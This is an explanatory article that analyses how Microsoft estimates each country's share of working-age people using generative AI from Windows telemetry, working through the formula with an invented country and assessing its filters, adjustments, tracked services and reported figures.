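# Measuring National Generative AI Adoption from Microsoft's Anonymized Usage Data

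## Microsoft's reports on how many people use generative AI

On January 8, 2026, Microsoft published estimates of how many people use generative AI in 147 economies. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of the world's working-age people (those aged 15 to 64) used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up 1.2 percentage points from 15.1% in the first half.

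Microsoft groups economies into a Global North and a Global South, its labels for developed and developing economies. Use reached 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South, but varied much more between individual countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had the highest rate at 64.0%, followed by Singapore at 60.9% and Norway at 46.4%. The United States, home of OpenAI and Microsoft, ranked 24th at 28.3%. China's rate was 16.3%, the same as the world's, and India's was 15.7%. Cambodia had the lowest rate at 5.1%.

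The ranking makes some of these gaps look larger than they are. Denmark, Germany, Poland, Taiwan and the United States ranked 20th to 24th, but only 0.4 percentage points separated Denmark from the United States. The United States slipped from 23rd to 24th even though its rate had risen by about 2 points since the first half of 2025, because South Korea jumped from 25.9% to 30.7% and overtook it. A country with a lower rate can also have more users. China has more than four times as many working-age people as the United States, so at the estimated rates it would have more than twice as many users.

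Microsoft estimates all of these figures from telemetry, the diagnostic and usage data that software sends back to its maker, rather than counting people directly. The data comes mainly from Windows PCs and tablets. Microsoft anonymizes and aggregates it, then adjusts for each country's devices, operating systems, internet access and population. It calls the resulting percentage "AI diffusion" and "AI User Share" interchangeably.

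### What "adoption" can mean

Adoption can mean having tried a tool at some point, using it now, or using it heavily, and the figures differ a great deal depending on the meaning. Microsoft has published more than one kind of figure. When it released its first *AI Diffusion Report* in November 2025, Microsoft announced that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years. That total includes anyone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never went back, so it rarely falls. AI User Share counts only people who used a generative AI product during the reported period. In the second half of 2025, it fell by 0.1 points in both Jamaica and Ukraine, the only declines among the 147 economies.

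The definition does not depend on how much people use the tools. A student who asked a chatbot for help with one essay and a programmer who works with one all day each count as one user. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) wrongly described the estimates as showing "how many people use AI daily", which Microsoft does not measure. Microsoft's own *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) said that "intensity of use" had risen in the leading economies. Its evidence was that 26 economies now had more than 30% of working-age people using AI, which shows growth in the number of users but does not establish whether each of them uses AI more. Microsoft repeated the claim about intensity in its press release for Switzerland.

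Figures for businesses add a further complication because they measure adoption differently. *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026), a press release carried by IT Business Net, gives two such figures alongside Microsoft's estimate for UAE residents, which had by then reached 73.3%. In a survey of 1,000 founders and senior executives for the cloud company AWS, 72% of UAE businesses said they had adopted AI. Pemo, a Dubai company that manages business spending, analyzed about 3.5 million transactions and found that 29% of businesses had paid for at least one AI tool in the third quarter of 2026. Pemo left out the AI features bundled with Microsoft's and Google's office software, so the true share of paying firms is higher than 29%, by an unknown amount. Microsoft's 73.3% and the AWS survey's 72% are close only by coincidence, since Microsoft's figure includes students and anyone else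 with a free account, while the AWS figure depends on what each executive counts as adoption.

Before Microsoft began its series, anyone who wanted to compare countries had to rely on a mix of surveys and web traffic data. Surveys of individuals come closest to measuring how many people use generative AI, but each covers a limited set of countries, and the wording and age limits vary. Some ask only about attitudes. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ClickOrlando, compared the January estimates with a Pew Research Center survey on where people feel more excited than concerned about AI. South Korea stood out in both, but enthusiasm is not a measure of use. Company surveys count firms, so a firm in which one department experiments with a chatbot can count as much as one in which everybody relies on it. Web traffic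 data cover many more countries but mostly count visits, so one person who opens a chatbot thirty times can look the same as thirty people who each open it once.

The main attraction of telemetry is that Windows runs on computers in almost every country, and Microsoft can apply the same definition of use in all of them. Microsoft's January announcement, *Global AI adoption in 2025*, calls the result "the strongest cross-country measure available today", but concedes that "No single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception." The claim to be strongest is plausible for coverage, but the individual percentages may still be inaccurate, because a uniform method can suit some countries much better than others.

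### Who makes the estimates and when they appeared

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a research group whose chief data scientist is Juan Lavista Ferres, produces the data, and the company's AI Economy Institute publishes the reports. Microsoft has called the institute its "flagship think tank" and, in its *News & features* pages, a research initiative on economic and educational change. The institute has research fellows and issues a separate report on AI use within the United States.

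The series began with a technical paper dated November 4, 2025, in which Lavista Ferres and four co-authors set out the method. Microsoft published its first report the same month and explained the report's scope in a November 10 post, *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). Of the report's three indices, one covered where AI breakthroughs happen, another covered the infrastructure AI needs, and only the AI Diffusion Index covered use. The report of January 8, 2026 dealt mainly with use. In it, Microsoft added figures for the second half of 2025, described a widening gap between North and South, and discussed the spread of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot.

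Microsoft then moved to quarterly figures. *Global AI Diffusion Index* (2026), posted on May 7, put the world share at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. The United States rose three places to 21st with 31.3%, passing Denmark, Germany and Poland. It led Denmark, the nearest of the three, by 0.1 points. Microsoft wrote that the country had "finally started to move up the national rankings".

The next update came on September 21, more than four months later. The world share had reached 18.8% in the second quarter, as Al Bayan reported in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The United States remained 21st, and MediaPost described it as stalling in its headline, but its share rose by 1.7 points to 33.0%, a larger increase than the world average's.

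| Period | World | Global North | Global South | UAE | Singapore | South Korea | United States (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% | 26.3% (23rd) |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 64.0% | 60.9% | 30.7% | 28.3% (24th) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 70.1% | 63.4% | 37.1% | 31.3% (21st) |
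| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 40.6% | 33.0% (21st) |

The periods in the table differ in length, and the second row's period is uncertain. Microsoft's January report gives 16.3% for the second half of 2025, but the company's Swiss press release labels the same number "Q4 2025", and the AP story on ClickOrlando gives the period as the three months to December. The rise from 16.3% to 17.8% may therefore cover one quarter or longer, which affects any growth rate calculated from the table.

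Press accounts of the September report also disagree about the UAE. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan gave 73.3%, as did the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad in *مايكروسوفت* (2026) and the Thai news site RYT9 in a report of September 28, 2026 with a table of the ten leading countries. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave 70.1% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026). The higher figure is almost certainly right. IT之家's figures for the world, Singapore, South Korea and the United States match the other accounts, but its 70.1% is identical to the UAE's first-quarter result, so someone probably carried over the old figure by mistake. The site also reported that use had risen in nearly every economy, and it would be odd if use had not changed in the UAE, the fastest-growing of the leading countries.

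The press release on IT Business Net also gives 73.3%, but it deserves less weight because its dates are inconsistent. One paragraph places the figure in the third quarter and another places it in the second. The release also pairs the figure with a worldwide increase from 16.3% to 17.8%, which belongs to the first quarter.

The September report appears to be the newest in the series as of early December 2026. The same press release, from mid-November, still relied on it. The lack of a third-quarter report by early December would not be surprising, because Microsoft published its first-quarter figures about five weeks after the quarter ended but took about twelve weeks for the second quarter. Another twelve-week delay would put the next report in late December.

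### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft sells AI products and also measures how widely people use AI. AP wrote in a January story on ClickOrlando that Microsoft "has a vested interest in AI adoption" because its business, like much of the technology industry and the stock market, depends on AI tools becoming more widely used and more profitable. Lavista Ferres replied, in AP's paraphrase, that his lab is looking more broadly at the topic. He also told AP that the lab was concerned about the divide between countries and expected it to widen. His comments are about the lab's purpose and do not settle whether the company's interest affects what the lab measures or how Microsoft presents it.

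The presentation is the easier of the two to judge, because the reports mix measurement with topics in which Microsoft has a stake. In its first-quarter report, Microsoft devoted several pages to GitHub, its site for storing and sharing code. It reported that code uploads had grown by 78% in a year and credited AI coding tools, including its own GitHub Copilot. It also suggested that these tools may be raising demand for software developers, but said it was too early to know. In January it described DeepSeek, a rival to the American chatbots, as a possible "geopolitical instrument". AP noted that Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek the year before.

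It is harder to say whether Microsoft's commercial interest would push the percentages up or down. High and rising figures support the view that AI has become an ordinary part of life, which suits Microsoft because it has invested heavily in AI. Low figures for poorer countries support its call for more spending on connectivity and digital skills, some of which would go to technology companies. But a world share of about one in six, with the United States in 24th place, is a modest result for a company to announce about its own industry and country.

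Outsiders can check part of Microsoft's work. The company has published its method and, with the first-quarter report, a downloadable data file. It has not released the telemetry from individual devices, so nobody else can repeat the count from the raw data.

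## How the national percentage is calculated

To get from Windows telemetry to a figure for a whole country, Microsoft has to allow for users who do not share their data, for people with other kinds of computer and for people who use AI on their phones. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind the series, summarize the calculation as a product of three terms:

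AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

"Desktop" here includes laptops and tablets. The mobile scaling factor is the ratio of a country's mobile web traffic to its desktop web traffic. The full calculation has more steps, and its last step adds and subtracts terms instead of multiplying them, so it gives a different answer from the shorter version described here.

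An invented country with 10 million working-age people illustrates how the calculation changes the numbers. In Microsoft's sample, 30% of the country's Windows users use AI, and the final national estimate is 36.2%.

The published method appears not to have changed since November 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which announced the first-quarter figures, still cites the same technical paper, and RYT9 reported the same definition of the measure for the September release. However, Microsoft's January and May announcements both list "internet penetration" (the share of people who are online) among the adjustments, and the formulas in the paper contain no such term. Misra and colleagues use internet access only afterwards, to calculate how common AI use is among people who are online. Microsoft may be describing its device and phone adjustments loosely, or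 it may have added a step that it has not published.

### Visits to AI services on Windows devices

The calculation starts with logs of visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), an article in the education technology magazine THE Journal, quotes Microsoft as using telemetry from "over 1 billion Windows devices". A person counts as an AI user after one visit, according to *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), where the research site Our World in Data republishes the estimates.

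Before calculating the share, Microsoft drops everyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, or about three minutes a day:

r = (users who visited a tracked service) ÷ (all users with at least 90 minutes of usage)

Suppose that 1,000 Windows users in the invented country send telemetry and that 200 of them are excluded because they fall below 90 minutes. If 240 of the remaining 800 visited a tracked service, the raw AI share, r, is 30%. If 20 of the 200 excluded users also visited one, the share without the filter would be 260 out of 1,000, or 26%.

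The filter is meant to raise the share. Misra and colleagues argue that infrequent users may do most of their browsing elsewhere, so Microsoft would miss their AI use and record them as non-users. They chose 90 minutes as a fairly low bar, but they report no results for other thresholds. In a later paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for the same threshold, which is to remove "transient or bot traffic". Removing bots is easy to justify because they are not people, but excluding real users, such as a retired person who checks email twice a month, leaves a sample that uses computers more than the population does.

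Microsoft's threshold of 90 minutes per month applies to all the activity it tracks, as Our World in Data notes. A person who spends two hours a month on news sites and one minute on ChatGPT passes the filter and counts as an AI user. *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, published in the newsletter AIport, misreads the threshold as applying only to AI services. It objects that Microsoft counts only people who spend "at least 90 minutes per month on the tracked services", which would exclude most casual users of AI.

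It is less clear what the 90 minutes measure. Misra and colleagues write of people who "only use the product a few times during the month" and who may be active mostly "in another product", but they do not name the product. They seem to mean time in a particular piece of Microsoft software rather than time at the computer. If that software is Edge, Microsoft's web browser, someone who spent two hours a month in Edge and used ChatGPT every day in Google's Chrome browser would still count as a non-user. The filter would then reduce the undercount without removing it.

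The calculation could also overstate AI use. Microsoft calculates the AI share among users who pass the filter, then multiplies it by a count of all Windows devices active in the month. The paper describes no 90-minute threshold for the device count, so the calculation applies regular users' AI share to rarely used devices too. In the invented country, this would add about 4 percentage points to the raw share if the logs accurately reflect how little the 200 excluded users use AI.

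### Blending with the global average

Not all Windows users share their data, and in some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, the vast majority refuse. Where the opt-in rate is below the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's raw share with the world's:

If o is at least O: B = r

If o is below O: B = (o ÷ O) × r + (1 − o ÷ O) × g

In these formulas, B is the blended share, o is the country's opt-in rate, O is the average opt-in rate worldwide, r is the country's raw AI share, and g is the global average of that share. Because g describes Windows users before any adjustment for devices or phones, it is not the 16.3% Microsoft published for the world's population.

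The invented country has half the average opt-in rate, so its own data and the global average each get half the weight. With a raw share of 30% and a global average of 20%, the blended share is 25%. The blended share would be 29% if the country's opt-in rate were nine-tenths of the average, and 21% if it were one-tenth.

Misra and colleagues defend the blending as a way to stabilize estimates and to avoid reading too much into noisy or unrepresentative samples. The formula suits the problem of unrepresentative samples but not that of noise, which depends on how many people are in the sample. A country with 10 million users and a low opt-in rate still has plenty of data, but the formula pulls it toward the average just as far as it pulls a country with 10,000 users and the same opt-in rate. In their 2026 model of US counties, Misra and colleagues instead give a county's own data more weight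 when there is more of it, and fill the gaps using neighboring counties, the rest of the state and the age of the population.

A low opt-in rate is a better warning of an unrepresentative sample, because the few users who share their data may differ from the rest. But a sample can also be unrepresentative when the rate is high. Suppose 60% of a country's users opt in, and 30% of them use AI, compared with 40% of those who refuse. The true share is 34%, but Microsoft would record 30% and, if 60% is above the world average, would make no correction. People who refuse may be more technically skilled and use AI more, or more cautious about technology and use it less. The paper contains no evidence on which is more common, so the direction of the error is unknown.

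Microsoft's use of the global average for rich countries with low opt-in rates is also questionable, because the average of a group of similar countries would probably be a closer match. For countries with very little traffic, Microsoft instead uses a regional average, reasonably assuming that neighboring countries are similar.

AIport objects that blending "flattens regional differences and undercounts actual adoption". Blending does flatten differences among the countries to which Microsoft applies the formula, but it undercounts adoption only where the raw share is above the global average. Where the raw share is below that average, blending raises the estimate.

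### From Windows devices to everyone with a computer

The blended share describes people who use Windows. To find out how much of the population that might represent, Microsoft estimates the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person:

R = W ÷ (s × N)

R is the device ratio, W is the number of Windows devices active in a month, s is the Windows share of all PCs and tablets, and N is the working-age population. The Windows share comes from StatCounter, a company that analyzes web traffic. If the invented country has 5.55 million active Windows devices and Windows runs on 75% of its PCs and tablets, it has 7.4 million PCs and tablets in total, or 0.74 for each of its 10 million working-age people.

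Microsoft does not use this ratio directly. In some rich countries it exceeds 1, because people have one computer at home and another at work, and a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. Misra and colleagues convert the ratio into a score:

F = 0.9 × (R − Rmin) ÷ (R90 − Rmin) + 0.1

F is the device factor, Rmin is the lowest device ratio of any country, and R90 is the 90th percentile, the ratio that only about a tenth of countries exceed. Suppose that the lowest ratio is 0.02 and the 90th percentile is 1.22. The invented country, at 0.74, lies 60% of the way from one to the other. Its device factor is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.64. Multiplying this by the blended share of 25% gives an estimate that 16% of working-age people use AI on a desktop device:

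D = B × F

Misra and colleagues label the device factor "% of Population With a Desktop Device" in the three-term summary, but it is a country's position relative to other countries on a scale that starts at 0.1, not a percentage of people. The table applies the formula to several device ratios, using the same invented minimum and 90th percentile for each.

| Devices per working-age person | Position between minimum and 90th percentile | Device factor |
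|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (lowest country) | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.34 | 27% | 0.34 |
| 0.74 (the invented country) | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1.22 (90th percentile) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 123% | 1.21, or 1.00 with a cap |

The distortion is largest in countries with the fewest devices per person. With 0.02 devices per person, at most about 2% of people have their own device, but the formula uses a factor of 10%. If a fifth of those device owners use AI, the true desktop share is 0.4%, but the calculation gives 2%, as if every owner used it. Shared computers, such as those in schools or internet cafés, would narrow the gap, but the constant of 0.1 does not depend on how much people share.

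Misra and colleagues explain that without this constant, countries with little access to technology could get unrealistically low estimates. This problem comes mainly from their own formula, which subtracts the minimum and so gives the lowest country a score of zero, however many computers it has. The constant raises that score above zero. Dividing each ratio by the 90th percentile would have kept every country above zero without a constant.

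A factor of 1, the top of the scale, means that Microsoft treats the entire working-age population as having a computer. A ratio of 1.22 devices per person does not establish this, because half the population could have two or three devices each while many others have none. Misra and colleagues describe a "cap" for countries above the 90th percentile, but their printed formula has none and gives a factor of 1.21 for a ratio of 1.50. Microsoft presumably sets such results to 1, since a share of people cannot exceed 1.

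Because the score is relative, a country's estimate can change even if nothing in that country changes. If other countries bought more computers and the 90th percentile rose from 1.22 to 1.37, the invented country's device factor would fall from 0.64 to 0.58 and its desktop share from 16% to 14.5%. The paper does not specify whether Microsoft recalculates the scale for each release. If it does, some of the change in estimates between releases comes from the recalculation.

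The rescaling cancels any error that inflates every country's device ratio by the same proportion, an advantage that Misra and colleagues do not mention. If people everywhere owned 1.5 devices each on average, the minimum, the 90th percentile and each country's ratio would all rise by the same proportion, and the device factors would stay the same. The rescaling would not remove errors caused by differences between countries in how many devices people own or how widely they share them.

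Dividing by the Windows share adds Macs, iPads and other machines to the device count, and it also assumes that their owners use AI at the same rate as Windows users. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this "may not always hold true". Mac owners may include more students, designers and programmers who use AI heavily, which would make the estimates too low. But some of the added devices are tablets that people use mostly for films, which would make the estimates too high. In the 2026 paper, Misra and colleagues concede that their adjustments "cannot fully remove platform-specific selection bias". The size of this error probably varies by country, since Windows users are a broader cross-section of computer owners in some countries than in others.

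### From computers to phones

Microsoft has hardly any direct data on phones. It estimates phone use by multiplying the desktop share by the mobile scaling factor, again using data from StatCounter:

P = M × D

P is the estimated share of people who use AI on a phone, and M is the country's mobile web traffic divided by its desktop web traffic. If phones account for 60% of the invented country's web traffic and computers for 40%, M is 1.5. If 16% of people there use AI on a computer, P is 16% × 1.5, or 24%.

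This is the weakest step in the calculation, and it contributes more to the result than the desktop data do. Misra and colleagues state that it requires AI use to be split between phones and computers in the same way as general internet use. They also assume that people behave similarly on both and that the relationship is stable over time. These assumptions could easily be wrong. People who use AI to write code or long documents probably do so at a computer, even in a country where most browsing happens on phones, and the factor would then be too high. It could be too low where people mainly use a chatbot app to ask short questions while they are out.

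The ratio also measures traffic, but Microsoft uses it to estimate numbers of people. If 100 people each load 20 web pages a day on computers and another 100 each load 30 on phones, phone traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic even though the groups are the same size. Microsoft would then estimate 50% more AI users on phones than on computers, even if both groups were equally likely to use AI. It would underestimate AI users on phones in a country where people browse more on their computers than on their phones.

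Misra and colleagues concede that their assumptions "are difficult to validate". They argue that scaling for phones leaves the underlying desktop trends unchanged and gives a fuller picture of total use. They are right about the desktop trends, but Microsoft publishes the combined figure, not the desktop one, and ranks countries by it. Two countries with the same desktop share can have very different combined figures because people in one do more of their browsing on phones. If Microsoft updates the traffic ratios between releases, a general shift from computers to phones would also raise the combined figure, even if nobody changed their use of AI.

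If a country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. A country's estimate therefore drops suddenly when its ratio passes this limit. For example, suppose two countries each have a desktop share of 16%, in a region with an average ratio of 1.0. The first has a ratio of 1.80 and keeps it, so its final estimate, after the adjustment for people who use both kinds of device, is 40.2%. The second has a ratio of 1.81, which is replaced with 1.0, so its final estimate is 29.4%, almost 11 points lower. Capping high ratios at 1.8 times the regional average would avoid this drop.

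The paper uses 1.8 because it corresponds to about the 90th percentile of countries worldwide, or 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A ratio that high is unusual but not necessarily wrong. Phones may dominate a country's traffic because few people there can afford a computer, in which case the substitution probably makes the estimate too low.

In later estimates for US counties, Misra and colleagues at Microsoft replaced web traffic with the ratio of smartphone ownership to computer ownership in a Census Bureau survey. Ownership does not depend on how many pages each person loads, so this avoids one of the problems above, but it still does not show who uses AI on a phone. Nor do the county estimates provide a check on the national figure, because the authors scale them so that their average equals the national AI User Share. In the 2025 paper, they suggested a more direct remedy, adding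 data from companies that track mobile apps and web traffic, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

### Subtracting people who use both

Many people use AI on a computer and on a phone, and adding the two shares would count them twice. Misra and colleagues subtract an estimate of this overlap:

A = D + P − (D × P)

A is the final AI User Share. The last term assumes that desktop and phone use are statistically independent, so someone who uses AI on a computer is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. For the invented country, the overlap is 16% × 24%, or 3.84% of working-age people. The total is 16% + 24% − 3.84% = 36.16%, which rounds to 36.2%.

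The three-term product at the start of the paper gives only the phone estimate, 25% × 0.64 × 1.5 = 24%. The last term would have to be 2.26 instead of 1.5 for the product to reach 36.16%. That number is 1 + M − P, so it depends on the phone estimate as well as the traffic ratio. Misra and colleagues warn that the "precise calculation involves additional steps", but a reader who put StatCounter's ratio into the short formula would get a result a third too low.

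The independence assumption is hard to believe. In the invented country, it implies that only 24% of the people who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone, the same rate as among people who never use it on a computer. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful at work already has an account, knows what the tool does and probably owns a phone, so they seem more likely than others to use it there too. Misra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true overlap is probably larger than their estimate and that this could cause "a slight overestimation".

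The overestimate could be large. In the invented country, the total would be 24% if every desktop user also used AI on a phone, and 40% if none did. The published method gives 36.2%, close to the top of that range, although the authors expect the true figure to be lower. If three-quarters of desktop users also used AI on a phone, which seems plausible, the total would be 28%.

The error also varies by country, so it can affect the ranking. Assuming independence inflates the estimate most where the desktop and phone shares are similar. For example, two countries could both have a published share of 36.2%. In one, phones and computers carry equal web traffic, and the calculation gives 20.1% on each. In the other, phones carry four times as much traffic as computers, and the calculation gives 7.7% on desktop and 30.8% on phones. With complete overlap, the true total would be 20.1% in the first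 country and 30.8% in the second.

A survey asking people which devices they use for AI would give a direct estimate of the overlap, and even results from a few countries would be better than assuming independence everywhere.

### From a percentage to a number of people

To get the number of users, Microsoft multiplies AI User Share by the working-age population, usually from World Bank data:

U = A × N

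For the invented country, 36.16% of 10 million is about 3.6 million people.

Misra and colleagues use ages 15 to 64 because the range is standard in international statistics, PCs are less common among children and older people, and a Pew Research Center survey found that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. But the paper describes no step that removes younger and older users from the telemetry. A 70-year-old's computer adds to the device count even though its owner isn't in the population Microsoft divides by. This probably inflates the estimates somewhat in countries with many retired computer owners. Rescaling the device ratio removes only the part of the error that all countries share.

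### How sensitive the result is

Changing one step at a time shows which choices matter most for the invented country. The row without the 90-minute filter still uses a global average of 20%, although removing the filter for every country would lower that average too.

| Calculation | Desktop share | Phone share | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's method | 16.0% | 24.0% | 36.2% |
| No 90-minute filter | 14.7% | 22.1% | 33.5% |
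| No blending | 19.2% | 28.8% | 42.5% |
| Device ratio of 0.74 in place of the device factor | 18.5% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Mobile scaling factor of 1.0 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 29.4% |
| Mobile scaling factor of 2.0 | 16.0% | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Three-quarters of desktop users also use a phone | 16.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| All desktop users also use a phone | 16.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

These differences are for one made-up country, and real countries will respond differently. Blending introduces no error for a country with an average opt-in rate. Some errors may also offset each other. If the mobile scaling factor and the overlap are both too low, the total could be about right by luck.

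Misra and colleagues publish the national estimates without margins of error. They do calculate uncertainty ranges for American counties, using a statistical model that produces 4,000 plausible values for each county. These ranges show how much the limited data could affect the estimates, but not whether the assumptions behind the national figure are right. Misra and colleagues write that their checks "cannot rule out biases shared across all counties".

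The lack of margins of error matters most for the ranking, where gaps as small as the 0.4 points between Denmark and the United States decide several places. Raising the invented country's mobile scaling factor from 1.50 to 1.53 changes its final estimate by 0.4 points.

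## Which people, tools and periods the figure covers

A Windows user becomes an AI user in Microsoft's data by visiting any of 19 services. Misra and colleagues list them in an appendix, by name only. Sorted by type, they are:

| Type of service | Tracked services |
|---|---|
| Chatbots from American and French companies | ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Grok, Meta.ai, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral.ai |
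| Chatbots and assistants from Chinese companies | DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen, Xiaowei |
| Chatbots and assistants from Russian companies | Alice, GigaChat, NanoSemantics AI Assistant |
| Chatbot from a South Korean company | CLOVA X |
| AI search engine | Perplexity |
| Image generator | Midjourney |
| Conversations with invented characters | Character.ai |
| Tutor for school students | Khanmigo.ai |

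Fifteen of the 19 tools on the list are general chatbots or assistants, so AI User Share is close to an estimate of how many people open a chatbot. The list has no dedicated tool for writing code, translating, or making music or video.

Some visits may involve no use of AI. The logs record whether someone visited a platform, as Our World in Data notes, so a person who opens ChatGPT and types nothing could still count. This seems especially likely with Copilot. Microsoft has spent years placing it across Windows and Office, as Vivek reported in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (2026), and people can easily open it by accident. "Mistral.ai" is the address of a French AI company's whole website, so someone reading its job advertisements might count too.

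Microsoft does not appear to have changed its list of services since November 2025. Its May 2026 report gives no new list, and in June Our World in Data still listed the same 19 services alongside the figures for the second half of 2025. There is less evidence for the September release. RYT9 reported that the definition was unchanged, but the definition does not specify which services count. A fixed list would miss people who move to newer services, so the estimates would understate growth. If Microsoft has added services without announcing it, some of the reported growth comes from those additions.

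### AI use outside the list

Misra and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the devices, users and countries they observe, but they do not discuss which kinds of AI use their list leaves out. Most of the omissions below are therefore inferred from the list.

| Kind of use | Why Microsoft probably misses it | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers in ordinary search engines | A Google search is not a visit to Gemini | Inferred |
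| AI in word processors, spreadsheets and email | The user never leaves the office software | Inferred; the entry "Microsoft Copilot" is ambiguous |
| Assistants in messengers, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp | The list has Meta.ai, a website, but no messenger | Inferred |
| Assistants built into phones | The data comes mainly from Windows PCs and tablets | The paper states the desktop bias; the rest is inferred |
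| A company's internal chatbot | It runs at a private address | Inferred |
| Apps that reach a model through a programming interface | The user visits the app, not the model's maker | Inferred |
| Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision | They often run in a programmer's own tools | Inferred |

An omitted tool lowers AI User Share only if some of its users visit none of the 19 services. Suppose 30% of a country's people use a tracked service and 10% use an AI assistant at work that Microsoft cannot see. The true share is 31% if nine-tenths of the second group also use a tracked service, and 35% if only half do.

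Leaving out coding agents probably affects the figure little. Programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code are likely to visit Claude's website at some point, if only to manage their subscription, and one visit is enough to count them. Leaving out AI answers in search engines could matter much more, because many people see them without ever having opened a chatbot. Whether those people are "using generative AI" depends on the definition, since they have not chosen to use AI in the way a ChatGPT user has.

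Microsoft uses the Copilot name for a free chatbot, an assistant inside Word and Excel, and other products. Misra and colleagues describe identifying "visits to specific AI sites", which suggests that they count the chatbot but not the assistant inside Word. Devlin (2026) reported in *Microsoft Earnings* that Copilot had passed 20 million seats, or licenses for individual users. There are about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 in the world, so counting these license holders would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the world share, even if all of them used Copilot and none used a tracked service. The real effect would be smaller. According to Vivek, fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers of Microsoft 365, the office software subscription, pay for Copilot, and far fewer return to it weekly.

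The effect could still be large in a country with many office workers. If half of the licenses were in the United States, they would equal about 4.5% of its working-age population. In the January ranking, only 0.4 points separated five countries ranked near the United States.

AIport objects that Microsoft misses AI in companies, industry and the public sector, which it considers the main driver of economic impact in many countries. The objection is fair where employees use a chatbot that their employer runs. Companies can also restrict the diagnostic data that Windows sends from work computers, which makes such use even harder to measure. But many industrial systems have no individual users, and some are not generative AI. These systems matter for a country's economy but don't affect how many of its people use generative AI. AIport's examples of AI inside other products come largely from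 China and Russia, where the list also omits popular services such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao.

Microsoft tracks coding agents separately, through GitHub. In its May report, the company counted 2.3 million pull requests associated with AI agents in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, although Microsoft's report describes it as a download. These figures measure the agents' output, not the number of people using them. One programmer with several agents can produce hundreds of pull requests, so the count cannot replace the data missing from AI User Share.

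### Ages 15 to 64

Misra and colleagues wanted to follow the usual international definition of working age and to avoid "diluting" the percentage with groups they considered less relevant. In the Pew survey they cite, 23% of all American adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. That older group makes up a little under a quarter of American adults, so it would have been about 6% of the adults who had used ChatGPT.

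That supports leaving them out, at least for the United States at the time. But Pew published the survey in March 2024, almost two years before Microsoft's January estimates, and it did not cover children. Microsoft's age range also excludes younger users, such as a 13-year-old who uses a chatbot for homework.

AIport complains that the age limits exclude active young people and older adults. The limits exclude them from the population Microsoft divides by, but apparently not from the telemetry. Misra and colleagues do not report the ages of device users.

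This mismatch can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a country has 10 million working-age people, of whom 8 million own one computer each, and 30% of those owners use AI on it. The true desktop share is 2.4 million out of 10 million, or 24%. Another 2 million older people also own one computer each, and 6% of them use AI on it. When the two groups are combined, 2.52 million of the 10 million owners use AI, or 25.2%, and there is one computer per working-age person. Multiplying that rate by the number of computers per person gives a desktop share of 25.2%, 1.2 points too high.

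The device factor can reverse the direction of the error. If the country would be at the top of Microsoft's device scale even without older people's computers, its factor is 1 either way. Including older people then only lowers the AI share, from 30% to 25.2%. The mismatch may therefore inflate the estimates for some countries and lower them for those with the most computers.

### Wording, and the 90-minute rule

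Microsoft's descriptions of the measure imply different amounts of use. The technical paper refers to people "actively using" AI tools, which suggests regular use. In January, Microsoft defined the measure as the share of people who "have used a generative AI product during the reported period". That definition is closer to the method, in which one visit is enough to count as use.

The stated population also varies. The January report applies the 16.3% to "the world's population" in one place and gives country figures for the "working age population" in others. The AP story on ClickOrlando repeated the claim about the world's population. The method requires applying the 16.3% to people aged 15 to 64, which gives about 860 million users. That is roughly one in ten people of all ages, rather than the "one in six people worldwide" in Microsoft's summary. Applying the 16.3% to all 8.2 billion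 people would give about 1.3 billion users.

Microsoft added the ages to its definition in May 2026, which removes most of the ambiguity, but the report it published the same day still describes 27.5% as a share of "the population in the Global North".

The 90-minute minimum applies to all recorded activity, not just to time spent on AI services. AIport misreads it as a minimum for AI services and concludes that Microsoft defines AI use as "sustained engagement" and favors "long sessions". Microsoft's definition does not depend on how long or how often people use AI, so two countries with the same share could differ greatly in how much their people rely on it.

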